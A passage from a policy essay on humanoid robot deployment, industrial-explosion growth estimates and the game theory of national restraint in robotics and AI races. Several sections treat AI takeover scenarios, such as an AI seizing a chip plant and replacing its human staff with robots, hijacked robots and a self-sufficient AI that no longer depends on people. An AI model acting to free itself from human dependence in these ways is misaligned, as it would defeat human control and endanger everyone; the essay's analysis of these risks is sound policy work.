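Company accounts give a rough idea of prices. UBTech's full-size humanoids, with related services, brought in about 820 million yuan in 2025, or 760,000 yuan (about $113,000) per robot. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per humanoid shipped, or less if some of the revenue came from other sources. The 2025 figure is almost the same, so mass production does not seem to have made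 AgiBot's robots much cheaper yet, unless the company has moved toward more expensive models.

### Who buys them

Most humanoid robots are used outside factories. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment or for research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% were for services such as guiding visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for logistics. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with companies that rent out robots for performances, and Unitree's G1 sells mainly to researchers and teachers.

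TechNode, by contrast, reports that more than 70% of shipments went to "industrial and commercial" uses. This is compatible with Counterpoint's figures if "commercial" includes robots rented out for dance performances. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging physical dependence, because a robot that performs at a shopping center does not replace anyone who keeps AI running.

The 13% for manufacturing amounts to about 2,900 humanoids worldwide in six months. Chinese factories alone installed industrial robots at a rate of 177,000 every six months in 2025, about sixty times as many. Even if each of those humanoids did a full worker's job, the effect on China's manufacturing workforce of over 100 million would be too small to notice.

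Recent growth has come mostly from services. The Chimelong amusement parks may have almost 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026, according to Infox.ru. The robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their project to staff pharmacies with robots from trial to regular operation. Much of UBTech's growth comes from a new series that interacts with visitors, although the company is better known for its factory robots. Ethan Qi, an analyst at Counterpoint, says the use of humanoids in industry and warehouses is still mainly experimental and expects it to expand more visibly in the first half of 2027.

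*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, an earlier and bolder Counterpoint forecast, predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Their share would have to quadruple from about 18% in early 2026. MIIT's goal of integrating humanoids deeply into the economy by 2027 depends on a similar change and seems the least likely of the ministry's goals to be met on time. UBTech expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026, up from an earlier plan of 2,000 to 3,000.

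### What humanoids can do now

The best-documented factory result comes from Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), in which Google DeepMind announced a new AI model for robots in November 2026. This vision-language-action model turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It was tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, a division of labor similar to MIIT's "brain" and "cerebellum".

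The robot succeeded 96% of the time. According to Phoenix's *DeepMind Releases Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long each took or the speed of the line. A failure rate of one in 25 is impressive for a general-purpose machine but would disrupt a car line, where a missing bracket can hold up everything behind it. A person could correct the failures, but whether the robot would then save any labor depends on its speed.

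Chinese companies have run comparable trials but have published less about their results. Liao reports that teams of UBTech's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial lines. Galbot announced a successful test at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. AgiBot has gone further by deploying groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. None of these accounts compares the robots' hourly output with a human worker's, so they don't show whether a humanoid is worth its price in a factory.

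At TCL's television factory, 99.8% of finished products passed. That implies a failure rate one-twentieth of DeepMind's, but the two aren't directly comparable because DeepMind counted successful attempts. TCL's robot also specializes in one job. A factory that makes the same product for years has little reason to replace such a machine with a humanoid, whose advantage is that it could switch jobs.

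General-purpose language models are also learning to control robots. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1. A simulated robot does not wear out or handle real tools, so a good score would not guarantee success on a factory floor. Anthropic also found that newer language models were substantially better at turning visual input into suitable actions. This suggests that progress in ordinary AI will improve robots even if a government restricts robotics research.

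Robot hands are improving too. The expert in Scientific American had set robots a series of everyday challenges and thought two of them, inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. The American company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations. This weakens one of Timothy Lee's reasons for expecting a long delay, the need for fine touch. His point about machines that break after a week still holds, because none of these tests measured how long the robots lasted.

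Demonstrations of humanoid robots have begun to include work that AI depends on. Tao and Zhang reported that at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 showed how it would inspect a power facility. Doing this at an exhibition is much easier than inspecting a substation in bad weather, and repairs are much harder than inspections. An electrician would still have to fix any fault the robot found, though the power company may need fewer people to carry out inspections.

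## The case that restraint gives ground to rivals

China's lead in robots has prompted warnings, mostly from Americans, that a country that falls behind now may never catch up. If so, a state that slowed robotics for safety would fall behind permanently. *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a March 2025 essay by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, makes the case most forcefully. Robots that could do general factory work would add labor around the clock, and SemiAnalysis thinks only China is ready to build them in large numbers. It calls this an "existential threat" to the United States, because Chinese companies would outcompete American ones in every industry.

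The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group for the North American robot industry, made a similar appeal that month, warning that without a national strategy the United States would lose the AI race as well as the robotics race (Fortune, 2025). The group's members sell robots, and it was asking for tax incentives. Both appeals warned against neglecting robotics rather than against deliberately pausing it. Binder (2026) considers a pause in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and argues that if the United States gave up robots and China did not, China would soon have far more industry.

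### How a lead could feed on itself

A robot that lowers a factory's costs helps it win customers, and the extra sales pay for more robots. Robot makers also learn from robots at work what breaks and what the software handles badly. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Advocacy Principles* cites developers' need for this feedback and training data as a reason to put robots to use immediately. Such data is scarce, and the country with the most robots in real jobs could collect the most.

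More orders also support more suppliers of motors, gears and sensors, and competition among them makes the next robot cheaper. SemiAnalysis estimates that a copy of one common robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Even parts with an American label rely heavily on Chinese components and materials. Robot makers also benefit from neighboring industries. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how electric cars drove improvements in batteries and in the laser sensors that autonomous machines use.

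SemiAnalysis's main example is the competition between GoPro and the Chinese company DJI in camera drones. GoPro probably designed its Karma drone in California and had factories in Asia build each version, so every round of changes took weeks. DJI, based in Shenzhen, could get almost any part within hours. In 2016 the Karma cost $1,099 with its camera, while DJI's drone cost $999, flew 50% longer on a battery and could avoid obstacles. GoPro recalled the Karma after some units lost power during use, and it later left the drone business. The example supports the point about speed, though a faulty drone might have failed wherever it was developed.

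Four-legged robots offer better evidence. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that Chinese makers had undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics on price by more than 90%. Humanoid prices do not seem to have fallen in the same way yet, since AgiBot's revenue per robot has held steady. SemiAnalysis also overstates China's progress by claiming that Xiaomi's phone factory makes a phone every second, six times the advertised rate, and has no employees.

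Rush Doshi, a former White House official, argues in *Balancing a Bigger China* that among industrial states of similar productivity, the larger ones tend to win over time. Britain industrialized first, but Germany and the United States had bigger home markets and more talent, and Britain's share of world manufacturing halved between 1870 and 1910. China now has twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States, and Doshi thinks America's position resembles Britain's in 1900, which would make standing still riskier for it than for a larger country.

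Doshi's figures also suggest a limit to the damage. China has about a third of world manufacturing, which puts the American share near a sixth. The United States and its partners together have about half, so the partners alone roughly match China. If only the United States paused, most of their combined industry could keep automating.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, suggests that a state that held back the use of robots would give up a more important advantage than a lead in the laboratory. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, deals with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses across the whole economy. Ding argues that these technologies shift the balance of power toward the country that spreads them through many industries,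 rather than, as the usual explanation holds, the country that dominates invention in a new industry. Spreading them, he argues, depends on schools and technical associations that give large numbers of people the necessary engineering skills. He tests both explanations on Britain's rise, America's overtaking of Britain before the First World War, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century, and finds that the evidence favors his own.

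On this theory, restraining robotics in general would seem to put a state at a disadvantage to its rivals. But Ding also finds that a general-purpose technology takes a long time to affect a whole economy, so a delay of a few years would not necessarily be decisive. A state could also keep training engineers during a pause, which would preserve much of what Ding thinks matters.

The theory doesn't clearly favor China either. In a 2023 paper, Ding judged China to be much weaker at adopting technologies than at inventing them. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* found the same weakness in AI, partly because Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. Robots have not yet spread through China's economy in the way Ding's theory requires. China installs most of the world's new robots, but three industries take the bulk of them, and the country's robot density is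 still modest. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, pointed to rapid growth in food and textiles in 2024, but installations in both industries fell the next year.

### Robots that build robots

The argument so far concerns ordinary competition, in which a leader's robots gradually get cheaper and better. In the stronger version, robots would build more robots without human labor, and growth would no longer depend on the number of workers. Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, describe this industrial explosion in three stages.

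In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones with the camera and microphone on. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers could become twice as productive and companies three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double once AI had taken over office jobs. They put the combined gain at about tenfold. These are rough guesses, but this stage needs no new robots, so a state that restrained robotics could still get whatever gain it brings.

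The second stage is a network of factories whose machines make all the parts for more machines and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate its speed in two ways. The first uses American factories, which each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. They could therefore double in two years if all that value went into expansion, and AI managers might cut that to one year. The other assumes a humanoid that costs $100,000 and works day and night as well as a very good employee. It would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories raises the estimated doubling time to about a year. After allowing for further complications, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots.

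Growth would then speed up as practice made robots cheaper. Judging from cost declines in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. In the third stage, when tiny machines build things almost atom by atom, the stock might double in days or weeks. They base that estimate on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, which is weak evidence for how fast factories could multiply.

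Binder reaches a similar figure with a more detailed method. He used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy consumes four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. An automated economy could put most of its output into expansion. If it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. If it reinvested nearly everything but gave up fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

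All this assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Binder means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could run robots too, since remote work already includes tasks that require spatial reasoning, such as animation and mechanical engineering. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. AgiBot's revenue per humanoid is already about that low, but none of its robots has been shown to be able to do a person's job for six weeks without a break.

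### What a five-year pause would cost

Suppose two states have equal numbers of robots. For five years, one only replaces robots that wear out, while the other's stock grows by a fraction *g* each year. The second state then has (1 + *g*)⁵ times as many robots as the first. That is 1.6 times as many if its stock grows 10% a year, and 32 times as many if it doubles every year.

| Rival's growth | Basis | Rival's stock after five years, if the paused state has 1 |
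|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | Illustration | 1.6 |
| Doubling every 6 years | The world's last doubling | 1.8 |
| 15% a year | China's stock, 2023 to 2024 | 2.0 |
| Doubling every 2 years | Binder, without fossil fuels | 5.7 |
| Doubling every 20 months | Binder, half of output reinvested | 8 |
| Doubling every year | Binder, nearly all output reinvested | 32 |

If both states' robot stocks grew at the same rate after the pause, the ratio between them would not change. To catch up in ten years with a rival whose stock kept growing at 10% a year, the paused state would have to grow its own at 15% a year, as China has recently done. If the rival's stock kept doubling every year, the paused state would have to multiply its own by 2.8 every year for a decade. American fighter plane production grew that fast in the Second World War, but only for a few years.

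Based on its robot density and 12.9 million manufacturing employees, the United States has roughly 400,000 robots, about a fifth as many as China. If China's stock kept growing at 15% a year, a five-year American pause would leave China with ten times as many robots as the United States instead of five. The United States would lose less output than this suggests, because people still do most factory work and doubling the number of robots would not double output. Once robots did nearly all the work, output would depend much more closely on the number of robots.

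How much a state loses by pausing therefore depends mostly on whether the pause overlaps with the period of fast growth, which some forecasters think is near. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past.

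These forecasts concern office work and research, not robots. If Binder is right that an AI with those abilities could also operate machines, a five-year pause that began now would last into the start of the explosion. If Timothy Lee is right about hands, repairs and unwritten know-how, growth could stay near the top of the table for decades. The difficulty for supporters of restraint is that a pause sacrifices little growth while AI can't run the robots, but also protects little. By the time people have most reason to want a pause, it may mean giving up several doublings.

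Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause on frontier AI, followed by an international agreement, and do not conclude that the United States should race.

### What could slow the growth

The yearly doubling in the table applies only to an economy that is already automated. Binder calculates that if AGI arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because existing factories make plenty of consumer goods but few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, but robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. A five-year pause early in this transition would therefore reduce total output by less than the factor of 32 implied by five yearly doublings, though it could reduce robot production by much more.

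Denain and Rivière looked at what factories and suppliers could produce under human direction. Production has been doubling every eight years for robot arms, every ten months for four-legged robots and every six months for humanoids, though they consider the humanoid figure unreliable because it starts from so few machines. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025, if humanoid makers bought all of it.

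If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and might be building 5 to 10 million. Even 1.5 million is more than 90 times the output of 2025, so the supply of parts would not prevent very fast growth. The effect on the workforce would come later. If each robot covered three shifts, 3 million robots would do the work of 9 million people, less than a tenth of China's manufacturing workforce.

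Shortages of raw materials seem less likely to stop the process. Davidson and Hadshar point out that economies have always found substitutes or better mines. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. Both arguments extrapolate from past experience to rates of expansion that no economy has approached.

Some jobs might also resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor. He is answering skeptics, but the same arithmetic also weakens the case against narrow restraint. A state that reserved one task in 20 for people by law could keep most of the growth for several doublings, provided that enough people could learn the reserved jobs.

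### Whether a latecomer can buy or copy robots

China came late to robotics. Chinese manufacturers' share of their home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 47% in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries*. That share has since passed half. Tobin (2025) testified to Congress's China commission that the government had aimed to produce 150,000 industrial robots a year by 2020, and that factories made 237,000. Some of China's know-how came from abroad. The Chinese appliance maker Midea bought KUKA, Germany's leading robot maker, in 2016, and the robot maker Siasun bought a German engineering school to train its staff.

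This is strong evidence against the claim that a country can never catch up. But China had the world's largest market for robots, foreign companies were willing to sell, and the leaders were hardly growing. SemiAnalysis reports that Japan installed 13% fewer robots in 2023 than in 2018 and that South Korea's installations had not grown since 2016. A state that ended a pause might face a rival that was still expanding fast and was unwilling to sell its best companies. Germany, for example, tightened its takeover rules after losing KUKA.

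Buying finished robots would be easier, and even China, the current leader, depends on imports. MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that China's humanoid industry relies on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia, although it is quickly replacing foreign hardware. A latecomer could fill its factories with cheap Chinese robots, but, as RAND warned, whoever controls the software updates could then turn the robots against their owners.

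Software is easier to copy than factories. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a leading American AI system, and perhaps the system itself. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race. So if a state paused robotics and lost its factories and suppliers, its AI laboratories would be a poor substitute for them. Germany already has trouble turning good research into mass production, and the University of Technology Sydney (2026) warns that Europe could get stuck in "pilot purgatory", where successful demonstrations never become cheap products.

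Rebuilding would take years even with plenty of money. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even under wartime pressure. At today's growth rates, such a delay would be damaging but bearable. But if a rival's output were doubling every year, it would quadruple in the two years a Western country needed to open its first new factory.

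## The case that one state can slow down alone

Some writers think a state could show some restraint even if no other state did. Katja Grace argued in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts that countries often hold back valuable technologies without a treaty. Few pursue the genetic alteration of human embryos, for example, although it might make them more competitive and they never agreed to hold back together. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, questioned whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. In 2025 he wrote that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this passage to support its case against racing.

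The arguments of Grace and Ó hÉigeartaigh, and similar ones made in 2026, are about AI in general, so applying them to robots is an inference. They suggest four reasons why a state might slow down alone: it could limit only a few uses, it would be giving up something dangerous to itself, it could buy proven machines later, and its example might make a rival less afraid.

### What it would cost to limit a few uses

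A ban on unstaffed chip plants would not affect most robots. Nearly half of the robots installed in China in 2025 went to makers of cars, metal products and machinery.

The direct cost also looks small. Suppose a chip plant cost $20 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, which comes to $4 billion of depreciation a year. If the law reserves essential jobs for people, and those jobs need 200 staff at $80,000 each, their wages total $16 million a year, or 0.4% of the depreciation. With 40-hour weeks and nonstop operation, about 48 of them would be at work at any time. Even if benefits and training doubled the bill, it would stay below 1% of the depreciation, and the robots that might have replaced these workers would also have cost money.

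This sum leaves out lost production. A plant idle for an extra 35 hours a year wastes another $16 million of depreciation, as much as the whole wage bill. If the plant were 5% less productive with people than with robots, the waste would be $200 million, before counting the lost profit on the chips it didn't make. The gap would widen as robots improved.

The calculation also leaves out growth. A hundred such plants would need 20,000 people. If the number of plants doubled every year, as Binder thinks output might in a fully automated economy, they would need 640,000 people after five years. The difficulty of finding and training that many people would limit the industry's growth long before their wages did.

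Paying these workers might also improve safety less than it seems to. An AI that had seized a chip plant would not obey a staffing law, so if capable robots were already in the building, it could use them to replace the 200 people. To keep AI physically dependent on people, the law would have to keep those robots out, so that replacing the staff would take a long time. Even then, AI would depend on perhaps 20,000 people at this stage of the supply chain, a tiny fraction of the workforce that Cotra thinks sustains it today.

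Definitions would probably loosen over time too. People already use "lights-out" for plants whose staff sit in a control room two kilometers away. A company could meet a staffing rule with employees who watch screens while an AI makes the decisions, or split one automated plant into several stages with a nominal supervisor at each. To close such loopholes, the state would have to regulate more and more machines, and the cost would rise toward that of general restraint. This is a serious problem for the claim that restraint can be narrow, cheap and effective at once.

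Companies could also build elsewhere. A 5% loss of output could well decide where the industry puts each new plant, even though nobody would abandon an existing $20 billion plant to save $16 million a year. If new plants went to a country without the rule, the first state would lose the industry and AI would stop depending on people anyway. Narrow restraint can avoid this problem only if people are nearly as productive as the robots the rule keeps out.

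### Giving up something dangerous to oneself

A state loses little by refusing a machine that would probably destroy it. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each hoping for treasure but unsure what is inside. Seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to join in. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States is tempted to race for superintelligence by the belief that it would bring a decisive military advantage, but that if this belief is true, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

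Governments might see the danger and race anyway. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. Grace's own examples for AI Impacts allow for this. If building the AI means certain ruin, a state should refuse to build it, whatever its rival does. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each side does best by copying the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a game model in which a state does better to pause, even while a rival races, once perceived danger passes a threshold. The argument therefore supports stopping alone only when a state thinks the danger is very high.

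Whether a state gains safety by slowing robotics alone depends largely on the danger it wants to avoid. It gains some protection from the hijacking that RAND's researchers fear, because a country with few capable humanoids has few to hijack, whatever its neighbors do. But a self-sufficient AI would endanger people everywhere, whichever country's robots sustained it. If only the United States held back, it would face nearly the same risk as before, with fewer robots of its own. Rendall and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AI itself, because the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

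This objection defeats the self-endangerment argument as it applies to physical dependence. It is also the strongest objection to narrow restraint, because a rule that adds almost no safety is not worth even 0.4% of a plant's depreciation. A state could still gain something by acting alone if its rival's robots were not yet good enough to sustain an AI, or if the dangerous AI could not access them.

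Other countries can copy safety research, so caution about AI itself has a benefit that staffing rules lack. In one of Grace's models for AI Impacts, the cautious side does best by working only on safety even when its rival puts all its effort into speed, because half of the value of that safety work carries over to the rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Staffing rules don't carry over in this way, because keeping a technician in an Arizona chip plant does not make AI depend on people in Shenzhen.

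The most encouraging figures for a lone pause also come from work on AI, and they rest on an assumption that is hard to apply to robots. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries racing at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. But the scenario assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after even a two-year joint pause is 79% rather than 7%. A country that keeps people in its chip plants has no comparable way to make foreign robots harmless.

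Gan also finds that some national rules lower a country's own risk while raising the world's. These rules slow the leader late in the race, when its AI is already very capable and the follower can catch up.

### Buying proven machines later

Early buyers of robots often lose money because of the manufacturers' mistakes, as Tesla did at Fremont. A state that waits can choose machines that have worked elsewhere, and it may pay less for them. If prices fell by 10% a year, the same robots would cost 41% less after five years.

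Late starters in AI also benefit from copying. Arbel and Tokson argue in Lawfare that knowledge about AI is "leaky" and that the competition has no finish line, so a country that falls behind has not lost for good. In Gan's scenario, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Gan derived the 81% from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to close it, so the figure is only as reliable as those assumptions.

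Robot software and designs may spread in much the same way, but suppliers and experienced technicians do not. If production moved abroad during a pause, a state could still buy finished robots, but it would depend on foreign companies to sell and repair them. This is the strongest objection to adopting robots later, though it matters much less if the pause covers only a few uses. A country that kept installing robots in its car factories would retain many of the suppliers and engineers it needed to automate its chip plants later.

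### Making a rival less afraid

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China is not racing toward artificial general intelligence. Its leaders have not made that a national target, and they mainly want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. If this is right, American talk of a race could start one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author Yi-Ling Liu, describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Visible American restraint might make their work easier, although one remark about a policy document is weak evidence for that.

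The story of a race with China also helps companies that want fewer rules. Transformer reported that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a 2024 safety bill in California would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the effect on American domestic policy a "deregulation sacrifice". A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so these motives are a reason to check the claims rather than dismiss them.

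The claim that there is no race is much weaker for robots than for superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese AI developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", and the last two describe robotics well. MIIT also referred to competition in humanoids in its guidelines. Observers who think China is not racing to build superintelligence do so largely because it prefers to put AI to work in the economy, and robots are a large part of that.

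Chinese factories are short of workers, which is probably a bigger reason for them to buy robots than fear of the United States. American restraint would not change that shortage. If a cautious leader pauses, a country that is behind might also see a chance to overtake it, a case Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Restraint seems more likely to reassure a rival when the robots have military uses, because each side watches what the other builds. Even then, eroding definitions would make a rule less reassuring by filling it with exceptions.

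### If China slowed down first

Most of this debate is about an American pause. Grace points out in an AI Impacts essay that if only fear of China kept the United States from regulating AI, China would be in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States, so it could also slow down first without immediately losing its lead. If China only replaced robots that wore out, the United States would need about 17 years to catch up if its stock grew by 10% a year, or a little over two years if its stock doubled annually.

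A Chinese pause would also limit the number of robots available to an AI far more than a pause by another state would, so the objection that one state's limits cannot contain a global risk is weaker for China. But the remaining makers would have strong reason to expand, and a long enough pause would give them time. China's policy is also moving away from a pause.

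## The case that restraint must be joint

Some people who want to slow AI think a pause can work only if every capable country joins it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, they think the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

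Their estimates are for AI development. The United States has no lead to use up in robotics, since China has about five times as many industrial robots. A government might therefore refuse to slow down first, even if it wanted robots to advance more slowly everywhere.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that all want peace can still end up in an arms race. Steps that make one state safer often make others less safe, and no higher authority can enforce promises between them. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

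Robots create a similar difficulty. Chinese factories buy them largely because they are short of workers, but the purchases also add to China's industrial strength, which many Americans find threatening. Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A robot arm can't be classified that way, because it can weld either cars or armored vehicles.

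Fear can also keep governments from noticing that mutual restraint is possible. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memo on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favored building. As Jervis points out, Nicholson never mentioned that neither might build. American warnings about robots mostly leave out mutual restraint too, since they compare falling behind China with keeping up.

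### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Whether two states could agree to hold back depends on how much each would gain by building alone. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a state likes the outcome better.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 2.5 |

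In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival restrains, the state gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If the rival builds, the state gets 2 by building and 0 by restraining. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

In the assurance game, joint restraint is the best outcome for everyone. Jervis calls this game the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. A state should still build if it doubts its rival enough. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoffs are:

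Restrain: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Build: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Restraint is better when 3*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.8. So a state that is 75% sure that its rival will restrain should still build, even though both states would prefer that both restrain.

How much trust the states need depends on the payoffs. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 80% to 67%. It would fall by the same amount if states valued a race at 1 instead of 2 because they saw it as more dangerous. With both changes, restraint would be the better choice at any probability above zero that the other state also restrains. A state could make restraining alone less harmful to itself by continuing to train engineers and keeping spare factory capacity. Jervis adds that a state that can withstand being cheated has time to wait and see what its rival does.

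Even a prisoner's dilemma can end in cooperation if the states play it repeatedly with no fixed end. Suppose they choose again each year, and any cheating ends cooperation for good. A cheater gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. A state gains nothing by cheating if it cares about each year at least half as much as the year before. If it could hide the cheating for two years, that minimum would rise from half to 71%.

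Jervis recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check on the other before it risks much. For example, states could limit new robots one year at a time. If the stock grew 15% a year, China's recent rate, a year of secret building would give a cheater 15% more robots. But if robots were building robots and the stock doubled annually, a yearly step would no longer be small, because a year of cheating would give the cheater twice as many.

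### Why the two sides may see different games

How much a government values building robots while its rivals hold back depends on what it believes robots will do. In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that robot factories will multiply so fast that the leader's economy will dwarf its rivals' within a decade. A government that believes this would see a prisoner's dilemma. A government that accepts the argument from physical dependence would value building alone much less, because robots that could sustain a hostile AI would also endanger the country that built them. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of superintelligence and call the incentive to cheat illusory.

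The assurance game helps only if both governments see the danger. If one believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will build, and the other should then build too. China's 2023 humanoid guidelines contained no hint of a shared danger, so supporters of joint restraint would first have to make the case that one exists.

More fear does not always make agreement easier. A government might think a race would be worse than restraining alone, but still want to build while its rival held back. Jervis calls this game Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. Publicly committing to a huge robot program could then be a bargaining tactic, with disastrous results if both sides tried it.

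### How rivals' numbers and knowledge affect risk

Two-player games leave out the other countries that could build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes "enmity" between teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

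When enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2, skill can count for up to twice as much as cutting corners. With two teams, the model then gives no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know each other's as well. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%, in the same order. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the two-team risks to 19% when each team knows only its own capability and 23% when both capabilities are known to both teams.

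Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams gamble on safety and they are less likely to win against many others. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

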